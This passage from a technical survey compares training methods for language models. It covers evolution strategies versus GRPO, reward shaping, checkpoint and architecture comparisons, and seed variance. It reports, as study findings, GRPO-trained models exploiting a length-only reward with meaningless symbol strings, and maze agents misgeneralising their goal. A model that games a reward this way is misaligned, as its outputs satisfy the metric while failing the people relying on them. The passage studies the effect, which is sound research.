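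The methods also behaved differently under a badly designed reward. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be concise by penalising the difference in length between its answer and the shortest correct one. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. GRPO with a weak KL penalty, or none, sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, but evolution strategies never did, even without a KL penalty.

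The nonsense cannot be attributed to the reward alone or to GRPO alone. The reward favoured it, but the evolution strategy earned similar rewards without it. The way tokens were chosen for scoring may also have contributed. Each copy in the evolution strategy always chose its most likely token, whereas GRPO sampled tokens at random and could by chance produce a nonsense symbol that was rewarded. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sampling at every token encourages this kind of exploitation.

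Evolution strategies were also more consistent. Over four runs, the standard deviation of the final reward was 0.004 or 0.008, depending on the settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. The GRPO figures exclude models that exploited the reward, so they may understate how much its results varied.

### Variety and forgetting

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the variety of answers after training with GRPO and with evolution strategies, using the same amount of compute for each. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics problems, its entropy on a separate science test fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under evolution strategies. Across three models trained on these problems, GRPO lowered the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, and likewise for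 32 attempts. Evolution strategies raised both rates on average.

Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less varied. But GRPO also produced the larger average gain in single-attempt accuracy, so its models may have lost variety partly because they had learned more. The scoring rule also matters, because in Qiu and colleagues' version each copy always gives its most likely answer and gets no extra reward when that answer's probability rises from 60% to 90%. Under GRPO's random sampling, the same change increases the average reward if the answer is correct. A fairer test would score the copies on sampled answers.

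Evolution strategies may cause more forgetting than GRPO. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with each method and tested it on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. With evolution strategies, the Countdown score was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

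The number of iterations strongly affects how much a model forgets when trained with evolution strategies. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies badly damaged performance on earlier tasks with 300 iterations per task, but did much less damage with 100. Even with 100 iterations, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points, while it rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Ba and colleagues argue that the forgetting in earlier work came from overfitting to small training sets. Both Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues used only 200 training examples per task.

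Abdi and colleagues blame the size of the weight changes, which were about a thousand times larger than GRPO's. Hoy and colleagues also found a large gap, with weights 87.3 units from the start after the first task, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. They explain most of this distance as a random walk. When the reward does not depend on the weights at all, the expected squared distance after $T$ iterations is

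$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. With their step size of 0.00075, 100 iterations, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, this predicts a distance of about 87. An evolution strategy with random rewards would have travelled almost exactly as far, so the distance says very little about how much the model learned from the real reward.

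### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

An experimenter can also approach the problem from the other side, by changing the reward in a way that leaves the best policies the same. Ng, Harada and Russell explained how in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add a payment for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

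$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. When the shaping rewards are then summed over a whole answer, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If the potential is zero once the answer ends, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the prompt alone. This sum is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking.

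For example, suppose the potential is 0.001 times the number of tokens written. A 500-token answer gains 0.5 as it is written and loses 0.5 when it ends. A simple bonus of 0.001 per token would not be subtracted at the end, so it would favour long answers.

If the version that later subtracts the bonus still makes answers longer than the original reward does, the cause must be how training responds to the timing of the rewards. This could happen in PPO if the value model is slow to learn to predict the subtraction. It can't happen in GRPO with one total reward per answer, because the total extra reward is the same for every answer in the group and subtracting the mean removes it. The program also has to subtract the bonus from answers that it cuts off at the maximum length, or those answers will keep it.

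The KL penalty does change which policy is best. With penalty weight $\beta$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The penalty is mathematically part of the objective, even if it is convenient to list it with the optimiser's settings. Clipping belongs to the optimiser, because it sets no target and only limits how training approaches one. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies without a penalty to several GRPO runs with one, so the objectives differed as well as the optimisers. Hoy and colleagues avoided this by switching the penalty off. Zhao and colleagues kept the penalty's weight at 0.001 in all their GRPO runs. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy under a penalty that small multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty hardly restricts the target, though it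 could still affect how training reaches it.

### Deciding when two runs are comparable

Optimisers work at different speeds, so the result of a swap can depend on when the experimenter compares the models.

| What the runs have in common | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | Computing cost, reward attained and distance from the start |
| Reward attained | Amount of training, and changes that don't affect the reward |
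| KL distance from the starting policy | Reward attained, which behaviours changed, and behaviour on other prompts |

Giving each optimiser the same number of steps is the easiest way to compare them, but usually the least fair. One step of an evolution strategy tests 30 copies of a model, which has no equivalent in GRPO. Qiu and colleagues therefore matched the number of training examples evaluated, and Ba and colleagues matched the amount of computation. Even at the same learning rate, AdamW moved the policy further than Muon, which worked best with a rate two to four times as high.

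Matching the reward shows whether a trait differs between models that have made the same progress. In the conciseness experiment, one setting of evolution strategies reached a reward of 0.919 with a KL distance of 0.81, while GRPO reached 0.911 with a distance of 1.59. GRPO changed the policy about twice as much for a similar reward, so learning more does not fully explain its larger change. But matching the reward can hide an effect when the trait earns reward. If longer answers are more often correct, an optimiser that lengthens them quickly also reaches the chosen reward sooner, and the two models may have answers of similar length at that point.

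KL distance measures how much the policy's outputs have changed, which is often more useful to know than how far its weights have moved. Zhao and colleagues found that Muon spread its weight changes over far more directions than AdamW without consistently causing more forgetting. In all four of their starting models, the optimiser that produced the smaller KL distance preserved slightly more of the model's other abilities on average, though most of these differences were within the variation between seeds.

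The prompts used to measure KL distance matter too. After Hoy and colleagues trained on Countdown, the median distance on that task was 0.20 for evolution strategies and 0.38 for GRPO. When they went on to train on mathematics, that stage alone shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.31 for evolution strategies and 0.01 for GRPO. Matching the methods' distances on the training task would not have matched them on other tasks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), found that reinforcement learning needs a larger KL distance than best-of-n to achieve the same reward, and warned against using the distance alone to compare methods.

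None of these rules makes the training data equal, because each policy learns from its own answers. Training both policies on one stored set of answers would equalise the data, but the training would no longer be on-policy. If the question is what happens when a developer switches optimisers, the difference in answers is part of the effect.

The models are therefore best compared under more than one rule, such as at equal steps and at equal accuracy. Suppose that after 200 steps one optimiser has produced a model with 70% accuracy and answers of 700 tokens, and another has produced one with 60% accuracy and answers of 550 tokens. If the second model's answers also reach 700 tokens by the time its accuracy reaches 70%, the first optimiser learns faster but doesn't otherwise favour long answers. If they are still 550 tokens long at that accuracy, the extra length does depend on the optimiser.

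## Changing the architecture or the starting checkpoint

If a trait appears under every optimiser, it may come from the starting model, either from its architecture or from something that earlier training left in the weights. Researchers often test this by repeating an experiment on another developer's model. Shao and colleagues did so and found that coin-flip rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math but not OLMo 2. Architecture is one of the things these models have most in common, so it is a doubtful explanation for the difference.

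### Why a change of model family is not an architecture swap

Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are all Transformers, the standard design for language models, and their architectures differ only in details such as where the network normalises its internal signals. Their training differs much more. Each developer chose its own pretraining text, and many also add mid-training, a shorter stage that uses higher-quality or more specialised text. The models come in different sizes, and experimenters sometimes compare a base model from one family with an instruction-tuned model from another.

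Changing the model usually changes the tokeniser too, which cuts text into tokens. Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token, while Llama 3 groups up to three digits, so "144" is three tokens for Qwen2.5 and one for Llama 3. The same numerical solution is therefore longer in tokens for Qwen2.5. Any part of training that depends on length, such as GRPO's division by answer length or a cap on answer length, will affect the two models differently.

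The prompts often differ too, because each model has its own chat template. Training history alone can matter as much as switching to another model family. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B have the same architecture, but only the Math version improved clearly when Shao and colleagues trained them with coin-flip rewards.

### Two architectures trained on similar data

A real architecture swap requires training models from scratch on the same text. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) came close with Olmo Hybrid, a relative of its Transformer Olmo 3 7B. The hybrid combines attention layers, which can access every earlier token, with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. Ai2 describes the two models as closely matched in data, tokeniser and training recipe, but its release page, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, lists two exceptions. The hybrid used a different learning-rate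 schedule and the improved data mix of the larger Olmo 3 32B.

Even if they were trained on identical data, the two models would not be equally capable at the start of reinforcement learning. Ai2 reports that the hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens. An experimenter can train both models on the same amount of text, which makes the hybrid the stronger starting point, or train them to the same accuracy, which means the hybrid is trained on about half as much text.

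*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applied part of Olmo 3's later training to a new hybrid model, including supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers. The newsletter article *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports substantial gains in knowledge but substantial losses in extended reasoning, compared with the Transformer. It tentatively attributes these differences to the hybrid learning differently from training data written by stronger models. The comparison doesn't show how architecture affects reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers.

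A fair comparison of architectures has to equalise more than the training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) explains that the size of the recurrent memory, the division of parameters between layer types and the geometry of the heads must also be matched by hand. After this matching, three families of models with recurrent layers in place of attention still recalled information less reliably than Transformers of the same size. Good scores on standard tests did not guarantee reliable recall.

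Such a weakness could change what a policy learns from the same reward. If a policy often fails to recall a number it wrote 500 tokens earlier, its long solutions will receive less reward, and rewarding correctness might make its answers shorter while making a Transformer's longer. Testing this would require pretraining both architectures on the same dataset and then training each with real and null rewards.

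### How well the starting model already knows the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose that surprising results in reinforcement learning depend on how well the starting model can already do the task, whatever family it belongs to. They call this model-task alignment and measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate is

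$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model gets two out of 16 answers right, its pass@8 is about 77%, although a single answer is right only 12.5% of the time. A high pass@k therefore picks out models that can solve a problem but don't do so reliably.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on logic puzzles. SynLogic and BBH are collections of reasoning tasks. Operation and Logic are parts of KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to require little prior knowledge. The scores are percentages.

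| Model and test | Alignment, as classified | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen, BBH | Weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama, Logic | Weak | 28.8 | 34.4 | 23.6 |

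Comparisons within a single model are the most informative. After training on logic puzzles with random rewards, Llama gained 8.8 points on Operation and lost 5.2 on Logic. Both scores come from the same model, so architecture and tokeniser can't explain why one rose and the other fell. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gains on Operation, because when Qwen was given the first 80% of each question, it reproduced the rest exactly for 40.2% of MATH-500 and for none of Operation.

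Conclusions about training methods also changed with the starting point. When Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen only to make its wrong answers less likely, it scored 68.7% on MATH-500, almost as high as with the full method. On SynLogic, the same training gave a score of 1.5%, compared with 42.6% for the full method. Someone who had tested only Qwen on mathematics might have concluded that penalising mistakes is enough.

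Alignment does not predict every result. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, although the paper classifies that combination as weakly aligned. The main text gives no pass@k cutoff between strong and weak alignment, so it is hard to predict how a new combination would behave. The comparison between model families also pairs a base Qwen model with an instruction-tuned Llama model. Llama may have had less to gain on some tests because it had already learned to follow instructions and answer in a suitable format.

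Nor does alignment explain how random rewards help, since a coin flip penalises correct answers as often as it rewards them.

### One architecture at successive stages of training

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run allow a cleaner comparison, because they share the same architecture, tokeniser and size and differ only in how far pretraining had progressed.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) used this design on the artificial task of deciding whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of ones. A quarter of the pretraining examples included the intermediate steps. GRPO training then started from different pretraining checkpoints. When it started too early, the model's answers grew longer, but the model could still fail to learn the general rule. Longer answers are therefore not a reliable sign that the model has learned to reason,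 even when the reward is for correctness.

Mao and colleagues applied the design to 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. From each checkpoint, they did four GRPO runs with correct rewards and eight with coin-flip rewards, each lasting 500 steps on generated arithmetic word problems. They define a checkpoint's reachability as the score that further training can reach under stated limits, and they describe three stages. Neither reward helps in the dormant stage, only correct rewards help in the receptive stage, and coin-flip rewards can also help in the autodidactic, or self-taught, stage.

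| Checkpoint | Before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pretraining | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

The move from dormant to receptive is convincing because the gains are large and consistent. The starting score can be a poor guide to how much a checkpoint will improve. Checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%, but after training with correct rewards they averaged 5.3% and 31.1%.

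The evidence for a self-taught stage is weaker. At the mid-training checkpoint in the table, four of the eight coin-flip runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four ended at 17.5% or below. Across all 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from coin flips ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Averaging the published scores gives a gain from coin flips of 3.7 points for mid-training checkpoints, compared with 1.3 for pretraining checkpoints. Mid-training made large gains possible, but most coin-flip runs still didn't produce them.

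The timing also depends on the task and the model. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought OLMo 2 to 97.5% on a task that required combining invented facts, while its best arithmetic score was 8.5%. OLMo-3-7B improved under coin-flip rewards only late in mid-training, and a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, didn't improve under them at any of the four checkpoints tested.

A similar order appeared in supervised fine-tuning, where full worked answers helped at earlier checkpoints than answers with the numbers hidden. Supervised fine-tuning has no clipping or group advantages, so the order probably reflects something about the checkpoints. But Mao and colleagues had to recover these scores from an old graph and had no results for individual seeds, so they treat the comparison as qualitative.

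### Best runs and many tests

Much of the paper's presentation relies on the best run from each checkpoint. If one run in ten reaches a high score by chance, the best of four runs reaches it 34% of the time, the best of eight runs 57% and the best of 32 runs 97%. The best run shows that a result is possible, but is weak evidence of what usually happens. Comparing the best of four runs under correct rewards with the best of eight under coin-flip rewards also gives the coin-flip rewards more chances to reach a high score.

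Of the 96 coin-flip runs from mid-training checkpoints, 15 ended at 50% or above, while none of the 200 from pretraining checkpoints did. This comparison is better evidence than the maxima because it uses every run. However, all 15 runs fall below 50% under a stricter scorer that requires the answer in the requested format, because the models produced more correct numbers without learning to present them in that format.

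Mao and colleagues also report p-values corrected for the number of tests they ran, because some differences will look significant by chance if enough are tested. They used the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After coin-flip training, mid-training checkpoints scored 17.3 points higher on average than pretraining checkpoints, with $p = 0.0078$, but correcting for 12 tests raises the p-value to 0.094. The mid-training checkpoints were already about 15 points ahead before the coin-flip training.

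An effect that fails such a test isn't always doubtful, because there may have been too few seeds to detect it. Under correct rewards, the end-of-pretraining checkpoint finished 81 points above the one at 34 billion tokens. But with only four pairs of seeds, the smallest possible p-value was 0.125, so no difference could have been significant.

### Identical answers, different learners

A stronger checkpoint may improve more because it produces better answers to learn from, or because it learns more from the same answers. Mao and colleagues separated these two effects by storing the answers in advance.

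The experiment compared OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining with the same model after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, only 0.13% more text. Each frozen checkpoint generated four answers to each of 500 problems, and a coin flip decided the reward for each answer. Each checkpoint was then trained on both sets of answers. In each of 16 repetitions, the two checkpoints received the same tokens and rewards in the same order, and started with identical adapters, small sets of extra weights that were the only part the training changed. Training used no clipping, KL penalty or entropy bonus.

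| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Before | Mean gain | Best of 16 | Runs gaining over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | Pretrained | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% | 0 |
| Pretrained checkpoint | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% | 3 |
| Mid-trained checkpoint | Pretrained | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% | 2 |
| Mid-trained checkpoint | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% | 6 |

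With either set of answers, the mid-trained learner gained more on average. The "damage" that Chen and colleagues calculate can't explain this, because it depends only on the answers and their rewards, which were the same for both learners. The answers may also have mattered, since both learners did better on average with those from the mid-trained checkpoint.

When the mid-trained learner used the pretrained checkpoint's answers, most of the mean gain came from one run, which reached 80.0%. Without that run, the mean gain falls from 4.5 points to 0.4. The median run ended slightly below its starting score. With the mid-trained checkpoint's answers, the median gain was 5.5 points, so that improvement did not depend on a single run.

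Mao and colleagues planned six tests before these runs, and only one stayed significant after correction. In that test, which used the pretrained checkpoint's answers, the mid-trained learner's score changed more, whether up or down (corrected $p = 0.044$). None of the tests of improvement was significant after correction. In the more favourable case, the mid-trained learner gained more in 11 of 16 pairs ($p = 0.21$ before correction). That test ignores the size of the differences, which averaged 10.7 points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 19.0. The evidence that the two learners respond differently is therefore fairly good, but how often the mid-trained one gains more is uncertain.

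A more serious problem is that some models answer the question and then invent another one, and the main scorer can pick up a number from the invented part. A second scoring rule, also chosen in advance, ignores everything after the next "Question:". Under this rule, the pretrained checkpoint starts at 41.5% and the mid-trained one at 14.5%, the reverse of their order under the main scorer. Training on the mid-trained checkpoint's answers then lowers the pretrained learner to 21.2% and raises the mid-trained learner to 39.3%.

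The difference in how the learners respond is even clearer under the second rule. The pretrained learner no longer looks unresponsive, because the same training makes it worse. The mid-trained learner's gain also looks less impressive, because its final score is slightly below the pretrained checkpoint's score before any reinforcement learning. Some of that gain could come from recovering an ability that the mid-trained learner's output habits had hidden.

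As in Schulz's second experiment, the training was not on-policy. The experiment also can't show which property of the mid-trained checkpoint matters, because OLMo 2's mid-training combined arithmetic problems like those in the test with a different general mixture of text and a new learning-rate schedule.

### Prompts without a question

A checkpoint's habits can affect training only if the prompts elicit them. To test this, Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from later in mid-training that scored 20.5% and replaced the training questions with random tokens. Half of the runs kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and the markers for question and answer. In the other half, the whole prompt was random. Each condition had 32 seeds and used coin-flip rewards.

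With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%, although the model never saw a real question during this training. Without it, no recorded score in any run exceeded 23%. The adapters moved slightly further from their starting values without the instruction, but these changes hardly affected arithmetic, so a lack of weight changes can't explain the stable scores.

However, runs that included the instruction ended at a mean of 17.5%, below the starting score. Four of them gained more than 10 points, and eight fell to 5% or less. The instruction's clearest effect was on the size of the changes, which averaged 12.6 points with it and 1.1 without. This difference stayed significant after correction for all 290 exploratory tests. The difference in the number of large gains, four with the instruction and none without, was not significant even before correction ($p = 0.125$).

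The two conditions also differed in their random tokens. The fully random prompts excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer", while the others could contain them by chance. The instruction is still the most likely cause, but a stricter test would use the same random tokens in both conditions.

### Drawing networks at random

Before these experiments on language models, researchers studying supervised learning had measured an architecture's bias without using gradient descent. They sampled networks with random weights, kept only those that fit the training data, and tested them on new examples. Because this method uses no optimiser, any preference for some solutions over others comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

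For a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, the chance of finding it this way is

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce $f$, and $P(S)$ is the probability that they produce any function that fits. Suppose random draws find one solution 70% of the time and another 30%. If gradient descent finds them in about the same proportions, it adds little preference of its own. If it finds the second solution 90% of the time, the optimiser matters a great deal.

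Drawing random weights until a network fits the training data becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. If each of 20 yes-or-no labels has an even chance of being right, only about one network in a million will fit them all. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) avoided this by approximating the random draws with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that behaves like a very wide random network. It compared the results with networks trained by variants of gradient descent, including Adam. Mingard and colleagues, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), extended the comparison to more architectures and datasets. They found that the probabilities for random draws and trained networks were strongly correlated, with smaller differences that depended on the optimiser's settings.

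Chiang and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), drew network weights at random until the network fit a very small training set. The resulting networks were about as accurate on new examples as those trained with SGD. In reply, Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), which also used small training sets, found that wider networks generalised better because of SGD, while deeper networks generalised worse because of the architecture.

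According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the strongest version of the idea is probably false for real networks. In that version, training is equivalent to random sampling, so architecture and loss alone determine how a network generalises. One noisy form of gradient descent would match random sampling in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time.

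These results don't directly carry over to reinforcement learning, which starts from weights that are far from random and has no fixed labels to fit. A closer equivalent would be to make many copies of the starting checkpoint, add different random noise to each, and keep the copies that earn the most reward. A trait common among those copies would come from the reward and the checkpoint, since no optimiser had updated the weights.

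### Data, scale and tuning

Comparing checkpoints of one model removes many confounds, but it doesn't isolate which aspect of the training data caused a difference. A later checkpoint has seen more text, and after mid-training it has also seen different text. To show that arithmetic examples caused a change, an experimenter would need to repeat the same mid-training without them.

*Echo Chamber* (2025), which Mao and colleagues discuss, varied model size and pretraining data before reinforcement learning. It found that reinforcement learning amplified patterns from pretraining, and that models of different sizes pretrained on the same mixture settled on different kinds of output. SmolLM2's failure to improve when coin flips set the reward could therefore reflect its smaller size, its data or the choice of checkpoints.

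Settings that suit only one model are easier to overlook. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate after 1,224 exploratory runs, all from mid-training checkpoints, and then used it for the pretraining checkpoints as well. The pretraining checkpoints might respond more to coin-flip rewards at a different rate. Models can also train differently under identical settings. On the logic puzzles, Wu, Wang and colleagues often found too few groups with mixed rewards to fill a batch, so they duplicated the ones they had. A model that rarely solved the puzzles therefore trained repeatedly on a few of them.

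Tuning the optimiser separately for each model would be fairer than using shared settings, but then both the settings and the model differ. Running the comparison both ways helps. If a trait differs between two checkpoints at a shared learning rate, and still differs when each uses its own best rate, the learning rate is unlikely to be the reason.

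## Repeating runs with different seeds

Comparisons of rewards, optimisers or starting checkpoints measure differences between runs, but runs with identical settings also differ. Training a model several times and changing only the seed shows how large that variation is. If answers grow by 500 tokens with one seed and shrink by 50 with the next, the growth in the first run was largely due to chance. If they grow by about 500 tokens with each of eight seeds, the growth is systematic and should recur when anyone repeats the procedure.

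Agreement between seeds doesn't show what caused a result, because all the runs share the same reward, optimiser, architecture and starting checkpoint. For example, GRPO's division by length and a reward model that prefers long answers would each lengthen wrong answers with every seed. *PRISM* (2026), which trains models to organise teams of AI agents, reports that one method stayed near 63% on a set of algebra problems with all three seeds, while another stayed near 75%. The paper attributes the gap to the training configuration rather than to an unlucky run. Agreement between seeds can support that conclusion, but it can't show which part of the configuration was responsible.

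### Why more test questions can't replace more runs

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One reward function gave credit only for correct decisions. The other added a 30% bonus when a correct decision depended on the model's written reasoning, meaning the model would have decided differently if its reasoning had stopped partway.

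They then measured this dependence in a stricter way. They cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler text, and counted how many decisions changed. Before training, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%. The gap of 12.6 points suggests that the content of the first half mattered. After training, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
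|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 | 9.1 |
| With the bonus for dependence | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 | 2.4 |

All six gaps were statistically significant in a McNemar test, which compares two conditions on the same test items. Yet under the first reward, the sign of the gap changed between seeds. The test results were correct for each model, and the gap of −7.0 would probably remain if Mendi and Bent tested the same model on more conversations. But the results don't show what the same reward would do in another training run.

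Mendi and Bent therefore argue that the unit of inference is the training run, so in a claim about a reward, each trained model counts as one observation, however many test questions it answers. The two rewards differ by 5.6 points on average, with a standard error of about 5.4, so these runs aren't enough to tell them apart. Someone who had trained one model per reward could have concluded that the bonus raised the gap by 18 points (seed 2) or lowered it by almost 5 (seed 3).

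The bonus might still have had an effect that doesn't show in the averages, because the gaps vary much less between runs with it. It may have constrained a behaviour that the other reward did not. But with three runs each, a difference in spread this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the gaps are normally distributed.

The same point can be put as a formula. If a single run has a true accuracy of $p$ and answers $m$ questions, its score differs from the average of many such runs by roughly

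$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ at 3 points and $p$ at 50%, this comes to 3.7 points for 500 questions and 3.0 for 50,000. More questions reduce only the second term.

When one run supplies several measurements, the simplest approach is to average them and treat the average as a single data point. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) averages three test episodes from each of ten runs and calculates its error bars from the ten averages.

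### How far apart runs land

Seed studies repeat either the test or the training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested each of nine trained models 20 times on mathematics problems, changing the seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME 2024. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent sampling on that test's 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even so, the gains that several papers had claimed from reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model were all within the spread of that model's scores before that reinforcement learning.

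Testing a model many times and averaging the scores removes most of this noise, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repetitions on small benchmarks. Repeated testing of one trained model can't measure how much the results of a second training run would differ.

More recent papers repeat the training itself. *PRIOR* (2026) does this for questions about images and charts, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) for programming, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) for mathematics, and *SD-Search* (2026) and *DAGent* (2026) for answering questions with a search tool.

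| Source | Model | Runs per condition | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRIOR* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 3 | 0.19 from one starting checkpoint, 1.08 from another |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B and 32B models | 3 | About 0.7 to 1.0 at 7B, up to 0.5 at 32B |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B and 7B models | 3 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| *SD-Search* | Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 0.8 |
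| *DAGent* | Qwen3-8B | 3 | Below 1.6 on each of three benchmarks |

These figures are much smaller than the 5 points that Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why* for experiments on one or a few GPUs. That handbook is self-published, but the coin-flip runs of Mao and colleagues varied even more. The spread therefore depends on the setup, so an experimenter can't safely use another paper's figure.

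The small standard deviations are also uncertain, because with only three runs the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. A reported 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true value of 3. The contrast between the two starting checkpoints in *PRIOR* is suggestive at best, since chance would produce a ratio that large about 6% of the time.

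Most of the figures average accuracy over several tests, which hides variation in the individual tests. In *PRISM*, the average varied by at most 0.20 points within each method, but the score on the algebra problems varied by as much as 1.94 points. A model's behaviour can also vary more than its accuracy. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the rate at which the 32B model's programs exceeded their time or memory limits had standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points in two conditions, several times the standard deviation for accuracy.

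Some of the variation in scores between trained models comes from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, an older language model from Google, 1,000 times each. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation in its scores came from differences in quality between runs.

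### Traits that change with the seed

Models can have similar scores on a standard test and still differ in how they solve it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

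According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that some runs produced models that used grammar, while others produced models that mostly matched words. The two groups occupied separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights, and an average over such runs does not describe either group.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of split. Di Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem, as if it had learned to seek a colour and ignore the shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the maze to cut training from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

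The first 100 agents had the same reward, architecture and optimiser (PPO). The seed set their initial weights and training mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many chose it while others still chose the gem, so a preference for colour over shape could not fully explain their choices.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the behaviour to the way images encode colour. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and a low value in the blue channel, so an agent can detect a yellow line using either red or green. An agent that relies on green should go to a green line, and one that relies on red should prefer the yellow gem. When they removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines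 explained 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

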